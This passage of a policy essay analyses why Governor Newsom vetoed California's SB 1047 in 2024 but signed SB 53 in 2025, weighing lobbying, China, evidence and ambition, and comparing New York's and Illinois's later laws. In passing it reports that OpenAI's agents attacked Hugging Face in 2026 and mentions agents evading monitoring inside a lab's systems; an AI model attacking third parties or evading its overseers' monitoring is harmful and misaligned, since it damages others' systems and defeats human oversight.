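The objection also gets stronger as laboratories rely more on their own models. SB 1047 required safeguards before a company used a new model for its own work, as well as before release. In 2024 a short wait before internal use would have barely slowed a laboratory's work. By 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code, so the same wait could have slowed work on the next model.

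But SB 1047's security requirement would have made it harder for China to steal American models. Andrew Weber, a former defense official, supported the bill for this reason, warning in The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California's AI bill threatens US innovation* that theft of a powerful system by "our adversaries" would endanger everyone. A rival that steals the weights of the best American model catches up with it immediately, so the security requirement could have preserved far more lead time than testing would have taken up. The benefit depends on how well the laboratories would have protected their weights without a law.

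Some supporters of SB 53 also argued that regulation would help America compete. Bruce Reed, head of AI at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, said in a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office that "for America to win the AI race," Americans had to trust the technology. This is plausible, but he gave no evidence that distrust was holding American developers back.

### What Newsom wrote

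Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. The only race he mentioned was the one "to regulate a technology still in its infancy." An NPR report carried by Michigan Public linked his concern about burdening companies to Silicon Valley's competition in "the global AI race," but those were the reporter's words. In his signing message for SB 53 a year later, Newsom referred to national security and called California a "global leader in technology," but again did not mention China.

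Newsom did not cite competition with China as a reason for the veto, which suggests it was not his real reason. Governors usually leave out their real reasons because they would be embarrassing, and this one would not have been. Politicians in both parties take competition with China seriously, and Newsom could have used it to present the veto as a matter of national interest. Instead, he wrote that California did have a role in regulating the national security implications of AI.

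Shortly before the veto, Newsom worried about California losing its dominance in AI. This is the best evidence that concern about China influenced his decision. He might have been thinking of China, but Texas or New York could also threaten that dominance.

### DeepSeek and the decision on SB 53

The year between Newsom's two decisions offers a rough test of this objection. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell by about 17 percent in a day.

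DeepSeek had trained R1's underlying model with about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3 percent of the compute threshold in both California bills. Neither bill would have covered that model even if DeepSeek had been based in California. Opponents of regulation could now argue that a compute threshold burdened American companies and missed their most impressive new competitor.

They also made the argument about China more bluntly in 2025. In his August letter to Newsom, Lehane wrote that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from the burdens on their American competitors, according to PYMNTS. In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) asked readers to imagine trying to win the Space Race with California's aerospace industry tangled in state rules. The same day, CTA (2025) asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him unchanged,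 saying the bills put the country's "global AI leadership in jeopardy."

Newsom signed a frontier AI law in 2025, which suggests that fear of China did not decide his 2024 veto. If it had, he should have found it harder to sign such a law in 2025 than in 2024.

Newsom could have worried a great deal about China and still signed SB 53, because the law doesn't make developers wait before training or releasing a model, and much of what it requires is publishing safety plans that large laboratories had already written. His signature counts against the view that close competition rules out any state law on frontier models, which is roughly what OpenAI was arguing in 2025. But competition may still have limited how strict a law he would accept.

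The final amendments to SB 53 only partly fit the modest view, under which one would expect them to remove duties that take up developers' time and keep those that make theft harder to hide. Dropping the audits would save companies some work, but not before 2030. Removing protection for contractors who report dangers did nothing to speed up American AI. Another amendment requires developers to report stolen weights only if someone is hurt, so a Chinese group could copy a model and California might never find out. It is hard to see how that change would help the United States compete with China.

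OpenAI has since shown that the same facts about China can support the opposite conclusion. In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. At about the same time, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Lehane warned of attacks by open models, many of them Chinese and only months behind the best closed ones, and said that people would need "really superior models to fend them off." OpenAI had also just paused some of its own training for two weeks. It accepted that delay and sought more state regulation even though Chinese competitors were at least as close as they had been a year earlier.

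### If the rivalry had eased

Newsom probably would not have signed SB 1047 even if the United States had not been competing with China. Andreessen Horowitz would still have had its seven objections, OpenAI its argument about federal expertise, and Lofgren her complaint that the evidence was thin. Newsom would still have objected in writing to the bill's target and its lack of evidence. He would also still have worried about California losing its dominance, since companies could have moved to other states.

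American laboratories would also have kept competing with one another. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that other laboratories would follow if one paused voluntarily, and asked whether anyone thought Elon Musk's company xAI "would ever slow down voluntarily." A law binding all American laboratories would have eased this competition, but the competition also gave each of them a reason to resist new costs, regardless of China.

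The answer also depends on how the rivalry eased. If China had simply fallen behind, opponents would have lost one supporting argument, and little else would have changed. If the two governments had agreed to limit frontier AI because they thought it dangerous, critics would have found it much harder to call the risks hypothetical, and SB 1047 might have had a better chance. But Congress might have had to pass a law to carry out the agreement, which would have strengthened the case for leaving regulation to the federal government.

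Some people would object that the rivalry with China influences state AI laws mainly through federal pressure on the states. In his December 2025 executive order, President Trump justified a campaign against state AI laws by citing a race with foreign adversaries. If that race eased, federal officials would have less reason to sue states or threaten their funding, and a governor could sign a stricter law at lower risk.

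This is a reasonable account of the pressure on states since 2025, but it doesn't explain the veto. In September 2024 Joe Biden was president, and neither the moratorium nor Trump's order existed. The closest thing to federal pressure was a few letters from members of Congress, who could not cut California's funding on their own. Federal pressure might have helped keep SB 53 narrow a year later, though an Assembly committee said only that the late changes were meant to address opponents' concerns.

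The talks between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026 may lead to a future test of this objection. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said both countries should keep AI "always under human control." Neither statement limits what a developer may do. If the talks led to rules that bound laboratories in both countries, opponents of a strict California bill could no longer say that it would restrict only American developers. If they fought such a bill just as hard on other grounds, that would suggest China had never been their main concern. The result would reveal less about Newsom, because his successor would sign or veto the bill.

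## The explanation from lobbying and the governor's own interests

Many supporters of SB 1047 thought the public arguments about the bill mattered less than who was making them. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) argued that AI companies opposed the bill because it would have made them liable for harm their models cause, and that their pressure campaign produced the veto. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that Newsom was "in the pocket of lobbyists" and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too.

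This explanation is hard to prove or disprove because a phone call between a donor and a governor leaves no public record. Most of the available evidence concerns who had access to Newsom, what companies spent, what voters wanted, and how those involved acted on SB 53 a year later.

### Who had the governor's ear

Newsom has been close to the technology industry since he was mayor of San Francisco. Google's founders were on the guest list for his 2008 wedding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Marc Benioff, who runs Salesforce and interviewed Newsom on stage twelve days before the veto, is the godfather of Newsom's oldest child. When Newsom faced a recall election, more than half a dozen technology executives and investors each gave over $100,000 to his defense. They included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive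 of Google, and the investor Ron Conway.

The bill's opponents also hired people Newsom knew. Andreessen Horowitz hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney to push for a veto, according to The American Prospect. Newsom had broken the state's pandemic rules by attending Kinney's birthday party. Y Combinator, which had never formally lobbied in California before, hired a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom. Conway held stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly lobbied hard against the bill, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

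Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, welcomed the veto and thanked Newsom for "siding with California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute" (Roll Call, 2024). Martin Casado, a partner at the firm and one of the bill's loudest critics, later conceded when speaking to Fortune (2024) about his position as a venture capitalist, "clearly I've got a bias."

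Supporters of the bill also had access to Newsom. KQED's *California Blinks* reported that industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied his office during the month he had to decide. Backstage at the Salesforce conference, he listened to two leaders in AI argue for and against the bill. He told the Los Angeles Times that on a bill like this "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He may have been joking about the number of calls he was getting, but if he was still undecided that late, people who could reach him by phone had an advantage over those who could only write a letter.

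The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested a less cynical explanation of how lobbying may have worked. He told KQED that many people in Sacramento can't predict what a bill like SB 1047 would do to the AI industry. If enough companies say the bill is dangerous, a veto looks like the cautious choice. On this account, the companies had influence because they appeared to be experts.

The members of Congress who opposed the bill had also received industry money. The American Prospect calculated that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees, with Google by far the largest source. The total is less damning than it sounds, because it covers their whole careers and all three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where those companies are among the largest employers.

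### What the disclosures show

Google spent $10.7 million on lobbying in California between July and September 2024, when the legislature was finishing its work and Newsom was deciding which bills to sign. It had never spent more than $1.3 million in a quarter before. The increase is weaker evidence for the lobbying explanation than it seems, because CalMatters found that $9.75 million went to two organizations that ran advertisements against bills to make technology platforms pay for journalism. That leaves about $950,000 for everything else, and Google did not report how much it spent on each of the more than 30 bills listed in its filing.

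Wiener himself thought Google was more focused on the journalism bills than on SB 1047. He said its activity against SB 1047 "was not a tidal wave" and happened mostly online. Two weeks after the legislature adjourned, Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor in a single day. The legislators had already voted on SB 1047, and none of the money went to Newsom.

The other sums from 2024 were small. Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of the year on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies. OpenAI, which hired its first Sacramento lobbyist that spring, spent nearly $140,000 in the whole year. Lobbying budgets are probably a poor measure of influence, since a friend's phone call costs nothing and a company doesn't have to report an op-ed as lobbying.

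Tech companies spent more on lobbying in 2025, the year Newsom signed SB 53. CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported that Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials, far more than in any earlier year. Andreessen Horowitz spent a record $300,000, though some of that may have gone to lobbying on cryptocurrency. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, reported lobbying expenses for the first time, totaling more than $200,000. If money alone stopped AI bills, SB 53 should have been less likely to become law than SB 1047.

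Companies also began spending heavily on elections, partly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. In the summer of 2025, Meta put $20 million into a committee to support state candidates who favor fewer AI rules. Meta and Google each gave $5 million to another committee, California Leads. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed a third, Leading the Future. It held more than $51 million by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

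None of these committees existed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so they can't explain the veto, but they might have affected SB 53. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, a group that favors AI regulation, told CalMatters that legislators "see that war chest" and worry about their next election. Newsom had less reason to worry because he couldn't run for governor again, though a national super PAC could matter if he ran for president.

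California officials can also ask companies to donate to charities and other nonprofits, donations the state calls behested payments. Meta made 34 of these in 2025, worth $1,245,000 in total, at the request of Newsom and a bipartisan group of legislators. Newsom's spokesperson said such payments do not influence the governor or any state decision. Google made one, of $10,000, at the request of Wiener, who wrote SB 53, three months before the bill passed. That payment is weak evidence that Google influenced Wiener, and the payments made at Newsom's request deserve some of the same caution. Wiener's 2026 campaign for Congress has also benefited from hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from Anthropic and OpenAI employees, according to Mission Local.

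### What voters wanted

The bill's supporters said that if Newsom gave in to companies, he did so against the wishes of most voters, but its opponents had a poll showing that most voters opposed the bill.

| Date in 2024 | Who commissioned, designed or promoted the poll | Voters asked | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a sponsor of the bill | California | 77% | Not reported |
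| July | AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favors regulation | California | 59% | 20% |
| Early August | AIPI | California | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | Bold Decision, promoted by the California Chamber of Commerce | California | 28% | 46% |
| Late August | AIPI | California | 70% | Not reported |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action, a sponsor of the bill | Nationwide | 80% | Not reported |
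| 13–14 September | AIPI and Dean Ball, a critic of the bill | California | 62% | 25% |

The polls disagreed mainly because they described the bill differently. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full question behind the Chamber's result. Voters heard that SB 1047 would create a new agency to decide how companies can develop AI, and would make "small startup companies" pay tens of millions of dollars if they ignored "orders from state bureaucrats." They also heard that such laws might drive jobs out of California, but they heard no argument for the bill. The claim about an agency had some basis, because Wiener didn't drop his proposed Frontier Model Division until a few days later. The claim about small start-ups was wrong, because the bill already had its $100 million threshold. After hearing this description, 26 percent of voters were still neutral.

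The wording of the supporters' polls favored their own side. Respondents to the national poll, published as Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), were told that companies would have to test for risks such as a shutdown of the power grid and add "reasonable safeguards." Even with that wording, a fifth of voters didn't agree.

The best of these polls used wording that AIPI agreed on with Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, the question mentioned audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It then gave the opponents' argument that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Voters still favored the bill by 62 to 25 percent. Their support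 was fairly soft, though, and the lead shrank from 37 points to 15 when the pollsters named prominent people on each side and summarized their views.

Wording also explains why the two polls differ on whether AI policy should be federal or state. In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred federal to state policy by 51 to 25 percent. The joint poll asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, and 47 percent wanted California to take the lead, while 34 percent wanted to leave the matter to the federal government.

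No comparable series of polls exists for SB 53. The closest is a Carnegie Endowment survey of 1,601 Californian adults, conducted through YouGov in the summer of 2025. It found support for requiring companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan to prevent harm. SB 53 requires the plan but doesn't specify what tests a company must run, so respondents seem to have wanted somewhat more than the law requires.

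Voters therefore favored regulation in both years, so public opinion can't explain why Newsom treated the bills differently. It also did little to restrain him in 2024. AIPI, which had reason to emphasize the issue, acknowledged that AI was less pressing to voters than other political issues. The investors who opposed SB 1047 would remember if he signed it, but a governor can safely disappoint voters who support a bill in polls and won't remember it at the next election.

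### Newsom's ambitions

People in both parties have long expected Newsom to run for president, so he presumably needed the technology industry's money. Jim Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, which campaigned for SB 53, said in 2025: "He needs money from the tech industry. That's really the equation." *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer shortly before the bill's final votes, quoted him but also gave the opposite argument. Most of Newsom's Democratic constituents didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves, so a candidate in 2028 could gain from having taken them on. His wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, publicly supported AI regulation.

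The timing of the 2024 veto slightly weakens the argument that Newsom wanted to please donors. Kamala Harris was then the Democratic nominee, and if she had won, he would probably have had to wait until 2032 to run for president. KQED described his ambitions as "presumably on hold." He still had reasons to stay on good terms with donors, but he wasn't about to ask them to fund a presidential campaign.

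The larger difficulty is that ambition could explain any decision Newsom made. If he had signed SB 1047, people would have said he wanted to look tough on big technology companies. A useful explanation has to predict something more specific, for example that he would look for a law he could show to voters without seriously angering donors. SB 53 fits that description well. His office announced it as a way to "both boost innovation and protect public safety." But a governor who sincerely wanted a moderate law would have signed the same bill and probably issued much the same press release.

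### Anthropic, Google and Meta

The companies that would have to comply with these laws did not act as a bloc, and some of them changed their positions considerably.

Anthropic's position changed the least. It came to favor the amended SB 1047 without formally endorsing it, and after the veto its co-founder Jack Clark called the bill "a promising first step." In 2025 it endorsed SB 53. In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, it contrasted the new bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did. It also worried that without a law, companies would be tempted to cut back their safety programs to compete. The bill would therefore require little new of Anthropic and would hold its rivals to practices it already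 followed. The endorsement could still have been sincere, since the same would be true of any careful company that wanted its competitors to be careful.

In 2024, Google wrote letters against SB 1047 and publicly thanked Newsom for vetoing it, according to The Verge. By contrast, it took no public position on SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press reported, though trade associations that represent it still opposed the bill.

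Meta opposed SB 1047 but called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. By then, however, it had started a political committee to elect candidates who would regulate AI less. Perhaps Meta could accept SB 53 and wanted to prevent stricter rules.

### OpenAI's change of mind

OpenAI's position has changed the most. It opposed SB 1047 in August 2024. A year later, it asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules through federal or European agreements. By then it had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, suspected that its real aim was to "make the number of bills go down." OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, and then backed the laws that New York and Illinois passed.

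In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to add monitoring of models in development and stricter cybersecurity rules to SB 53. The Next Web reported that no other major laboratory had asked for changes to the law. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard. Its global affairs chief, Lehane, also wanted a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a way to pause development.

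On a charitable reading, OpenAI learned from the attack, which had exposed how little SB 53 says about models in testing. The company said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," so it knew the burden it was asking other developers to accept. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a frequent critic of OpenAI, welcomed the proposal. He said policymakers still find it novel that a model can be dangerous before release, and that it helps to hear this from OpenAI.

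Others were more suspicious. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that expensive monitoring rules could act as a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had told Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb such costs and young companies often couldn't. But SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the new rules would protect OpenAI in this way only if California extended them to smaller firms. A more convincing suspicion is that OpenAI had already started paying for better security and wanted the law to make Google, Anthropic and xAI do the same.

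The journalist Pranav Dixit pointed out that OpenAI also benefits by advertising how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then taking credit for slowing them down. The request also came in the last days of the legislative session, when there was little time to pass anything.

OpenAI's request supports both readings. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This covers the attack on Hugging Face almost exactly, but not an agent that evades monitoring inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI wanted a stronger disclosure law, but it didn't ask California to restore the audits or liability in SB 1047, the bill it fought in 2024. Kimura thought the company could be seeking an advantage and also be right that the rules were needed, which seems the most sensible view.

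### Why lobbying did not stop SB 53

The hardest fact for the lobbying explanation is that companies and trade associations also lobbied against SB 53, and Newsom signed it.

SB 53 drew much less opposition than SB 1047. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations that registered against SB 1047. In September 2025 the Assembly privacy committee listed nine against SB 53, four of which said they would drop their opposition if Wiener amended the bill further. None of the nine was an AI developer or an investment firm. Transformer reported that the remaining opponents complained mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers.

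A split in the industry explains some of this. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 let Newsom say that a leading developer wanted the law. But the industry had also been divided in 2024, when Anthropic leaned towards SB 1047 and Musk endorsed it. The companies' positions had changed far less than the text of the bill. After Wiener's late cuts, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies thanked him for "meaningful improvements" even as they asked for more. The narrower text seems to have satisfied most of SB 1047's opponents, or at least left them too little to fight about.

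Newsom does not do whatever technology companies ask. He signed a 2022 law on children's online privacy that the industry challenged in court, and a 2024 law against addictive social media feeds that two of its trade associations opposed. Lobbying may still matter in a weaker way, if he avoids signing bills that the largest companies strongly oppose. This would fit his decisions on SB 1047 and SB 53. It would also fit his veto of AB 1064, a bill to restrict children's use of AI chatbots, two weeks after he signed SB 53. PYMNTS called that veto a "climb-down." But he would have acted the same way without any lobbying if he believed that strict rules on large companies were bad for California.

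### Dean Ball's view

Most commentators dismissed Newsom's stated reasons for the veto. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought Newsom really acted out of worry about the industry, because of successful lobbying, out of presidential ambition, or from some combination of these. He rejected the idea that Newsom would have signed a bill covering more models, and the later history of SB 53 supports him. But he acknowledged that one person, Dean Ball, took at least some of the veto message as genuine.

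Ball opposed SB 1047 but did not celebrate its veto. He believed Newsom's promise of more regulation and feared it would mean endless rules about particular uses of AI. He pointed out that an order from Newsom already required companies bidding for state contracts to document every use of generative AI. Newsom kept his promise to legislate, but SB 53 regulates developers rather than uses.

Ball's record may be better evidence than his reading of the message. He worked as an AI adviser in the Trump White House for part of 2025, and in early September, after leaving, he put the chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 at about 75 percent. He doubted the bill would make ordinary Americans trust AI companies more, but said "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." Ball had been a prominent critic of SB 1047, yet he found its successor tolerable because of its contents. Newsom could have reached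 the same conclusion on the merits, even if the people calling him also had money at stake.

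## Which explanation fits both outcomes, and what later bills add

If Newsom judged the bills on their merits, as Ball did, both decisions should fit at least one of the objections that critics raised in public. If he was giving way to companies or donors, both decisions should fit what they would tolerate. The table compares the explanations this way.

| Explanation of the veto | Does the veto message give it? | Did SB 53 remove its ground? | Did opponents press it in 2025? | What it predicts for 2025 | What happened |
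|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin evidence | Yes | Partly, since disclosure needs less proof than a duty of care | Rarely | Newsom signs a law that gathers evidence | He signed one, after Wiener had cut its audits and narrowed its incident reports |
| Wrong target | Yes | No | Yes, though they mainly attacked the revenue threshold | He rejects another law based on size | He signed one with the same compute threshold |
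| Costs to start-ups | Only in a general remark about innovation | Mostly, but SB 1047 also exempted nearly all of them | Yes, as a fear of 50 different state laws | He signs a bill that spares start-ups | He signed one, but he had vetoed another |
| Harm to open models | No, though he raised it twelve days earlier | Yes | Hardly at all | He signs once the shutdown duty and new liability are gone | He signed |
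| Federal jurisdiction | No, he rejected it | No, apart from a federal option for incident reports | Yes | He vetoes any state law on frontier models | He signed, citing federal inaction |
| Competition with China | No | Mostly, since SB 53 makes nobody wait to release a model | Yes, more bluntly than in 2024 | He accepts only a law that costs developers little time | He signed such a law |
| Company lobbying | No | Mostly, since large developers had less to fight | Far fewer groups lobbied against the bill | He signs only what the largest companies can live with | He signed after most of them had gone quiet |
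| Newsom's ambitions | No | Perhaps, since a milder law was less likely to anger donors | They had no reason to | He looks for a law he can show voters without angering donors | He signed one, as a sincere moderate would have |

The federal explanation fits the two outcomes worst, since it predicts two vetoes. Newsom's objection to choosing models by size fits almost as badly. Costs to start-ups can't explain the difference either, because both bills left out nearly all start-ups.

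The explanations based on thin evidence, open models, China and lobbying all fit both outcomes reasonably well, largely because SB 53 had no duty of care, no new liability and no shutdown requirement. A governor with any of those four concerns would have found that bill easier to sign. The ambition explanation also fits, but it could easily have explained a second veto too.

An outcome supports an explanation only if the rival explanations made that outcome less likely. Suppose Newsom had an 80 percent chance of signing SB 53 if he had vetoed SB 1047 because of thin evidence or lobbying, and a 20 percent chance if he had vetoed it because of federal jurisdiction. His signature would then quadruple the odds of the evidence explanation against the federal one, but leave the odds between evidence and lobbying unchanged. These numbers are invented, but the real ones probably follow the same pattern.

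The September 2025 amendments help a little more in choosing between the explanations. Their cuts to audits and incident reports make more sense if the governor wanted a law the largest companies could accept than if he wanted evidence. But nobody has confirmed that his staff asked for those cuts or welcomed them.

### Regulation, or liability and audits

Newsom signed SB 53, so he can't have objected to all regulation of frontier models. People disagree about which parts of SB 1047 he couldn't accept, but most who have thought about it suspect its liability and audit provisions.

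The evidence about the audits is better, because they were in the July 2025 text of SB 53 and were removed while Newsom's administration was negotiating. But they would have started only in 2030, so they seem unlikely to have endangered the bill. Wiener never put SB 1047's duty of care or its damages into SB 53, so Newsom never had to decide on them again.

A law on another subject shows that he had no general objection to either. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots, those that act as a friend or partner. It requires their operators to assess the risks to children and undergo independent child safety audits. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) says no other state requires such audits. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue. WilmerHale found no similar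 right in the other AI and privacy bills it reviewed from that session.

SB 1119 fits Newsom's 2024 veto message surprisingly well. It regulates a particular use, and the evidence of harm was no longer speculative, because families had already sued chatbot companies over the deaths of children. It is also the kind of bill that few politicians want to be seen opposing. So what couldn't become law in 2024 was probably liability and audits for the largest developers over catastrophes that hadn't happened yet, rather than liability and audits in general.

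Disclosure, by contrast, has become acceptable to people who usually distrust regulation. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Persuaded or pressed

If the governor vetoed SB 1047 because its critics convinced him, he should change his mind when the evidence changes, but if he vetoed it because companies pressed him, he should change his mind when they change their position. Anyone trying to pass a stricter law would need better evidence in the first case and a deal with the industry in the second.

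It is hard to tell persuasion from lobbying in Newsom's case, partly because he learned about the bill from people with a stake in it. If a friend who invests in AI tells a governor that a bill will wreck the industry, and the governor believes it, he has been both persuaded and lobbied.

Newsom's later decisions show that business opposition alone isn't enough to make him veto a bill. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition to SB 947, which restricts employers' use of automated systems to discipline or fire people. Newsom had vetoed a different version in 2025, but he signed this one on 30 September 2026, the last day he could act. However, the Chamber is a broad business group, so its defeat doesn't show what Newsom would do if the largest AI developers all fought a bill.

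Those developers have changed their positions too. In 2024 Anthropic wanted governments and companies to develop third-party testing gradually. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was time "to go beyond transparency." He proposed mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI auditors, quotes both positions.

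Amodei published that essay before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI asked California for stricter rules after the attack. By autumn 2026, the evidence and the companies' positions had both shifted in the same direction, so a governor who now accepted a stricter law could be responding to either.

### The bill or the circumstances

The *California Tech Legislation Roundup* from EPIC, a privacy research group, called SB 53 a "pared down version" of SB 1047. People who emphasize this think Newsom would have signed something like SB 53 in 2024 if Wiener had sent it to him. Others emphasize how much happened between the veto and the signing. The Working Group published its report, Trump replaced Biden, and Congress tried and failed to stop the states from regulating AI.

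Two facts favor the explanation that the bills' text, rather than changed circumstances, led to the different outcomes. First, on 28 September 2024, the day before the veto, Newsom signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they used for training. He was therefore willing to impose a disclosure rule on AI developers in 2024. Second, circumstances had already changed by July 2025, but SB 53 still became narrower before it reached him. If the new circumstances had been enough for him to sign, Wiener could have kept the July text.

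Neither fact is conclusive. A summary of training data has little to do with catastrophe, and Wiener may have made cuts that Newsom would never have insisted on. The circumstances probably affected how much Newsom wanted to sign an AI law in 2025, but they do less to explain why the law took the form it did.

### Why two decisions cannot isolate a cause

The usual way to find a cause from two cases is to compare cases that are alike in everything except one factor. Between September 2024 and September 2025 at least seven things changed:

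- the text of the bill
- the advice Newsom had from experts he had chosen
- his staff's part in the negotiations
- the president
- the strength of the industry's opposition
- the quality of Chinese models
- Newsom's own prospects, since Harris's defeat left the 2028 nomination open

Any one of these seven factors, or any combination of them, could have made the difference between the veto and the signature. That gives 127 possible explanations, all consistent with the two outcomes. The drafts and the timing make some much more plausible than others, but they can't establish which one is correct.

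Factors that stayed the same can't by themselves explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. Voters favored regulation in both years, the trade associations opposed both bills, and Newsom was close to the technology industry throughout. A constant factor may still have limited what he would sign. If his friendships made him unwilling to sign anything the largest companies strongly opposed, they influenced both decisions, and the outcome changed only because those companies did not strongly oppose SB 53.

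The two decisions were also not independent. Newsom created the Working Group because of the veto, and Wiener wrote SB 53 knowing why SB 1047 had failed. Legislators try to send a governor bills he will sign, so Newsom's signature on SB 53 partly reflects how well Wiener predicted what he would accept. Later bills, with other governors and different provisions, help avoid some of these problems.

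### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before Wiener added any duties on developers to SB 53. The bill, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 as enacted, because it would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

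Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, a common arrangement in the state. The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Much of the rest now follows SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with California's 15 days, and added an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

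Hochul had none of Newsom's history with Silicon Valley, but she still cut the provision that most resembled SB 1047. That counts against explanations that depend on Newsom personally, such as his friendships or his hopes for 2028. She also signed the bill shortly after Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws, which counts against the federal explanation.

New York is a less independent test than it looks, however, because by December Hochul could copy SB 53. She could avoid a fight by telling companies they would face much the same rules in both states. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, she might have copied that bill instead.

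### Illinois's SB 315

On 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, written by Representative Daniel Didech. It requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year; neither California nor New York requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law applies from January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

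Otherwise, Illinois mostly kept to the existing model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's definitions and thresholds closely track those of the other two states. Illinois left out SB 1047's duty of care, but it added stronger internal channels for whistleblowers and barred its cities and counties from regulating AI.

Illinois's law shows that a state can enact mandatory audits of frontier developers, and OpenAI even supported it. Pritzker signed it ten days before Hugging Face announced the attack, so Illinois didn't need that incident to justify audits. This makes it harder to argue that SB 1047 was vetoed because of its audits. Liability is the better explanation, since all three states have left SB 1047's duty of care out of their laws.

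Illinois differs from California in ways that support two of the other explanations. Few frontier developers are based there, so Pritzker had less reason than Newsom to worry about losing them. Like Newsom, Pritzker is mentioned as a possible presidential candidate, but he is a billionaire who has largely paid for his own campaigns and doesn't need technology donors. Either difference could explain why Illinois has audits and California doesn't.

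Pritzker complained that many people in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from a lack of regulation, according to the Daily Herald. Legislators estimated that the three states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty (2026)). Large developers that do business in Illinois will soon have to pay for an audit there anyway. If California required a similar audit and accepted the same report, developers would pay little more, so cost would be a weaker reason to refuse audits in 2027 than it was in 2025.

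### California's SB 813

California's own law on outside checks, SB 813, is voluntary. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced it in February 2025. As introduced, it would have private bodies certify AI systems and give developers with a certificate some protection in lawsuits over harm, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

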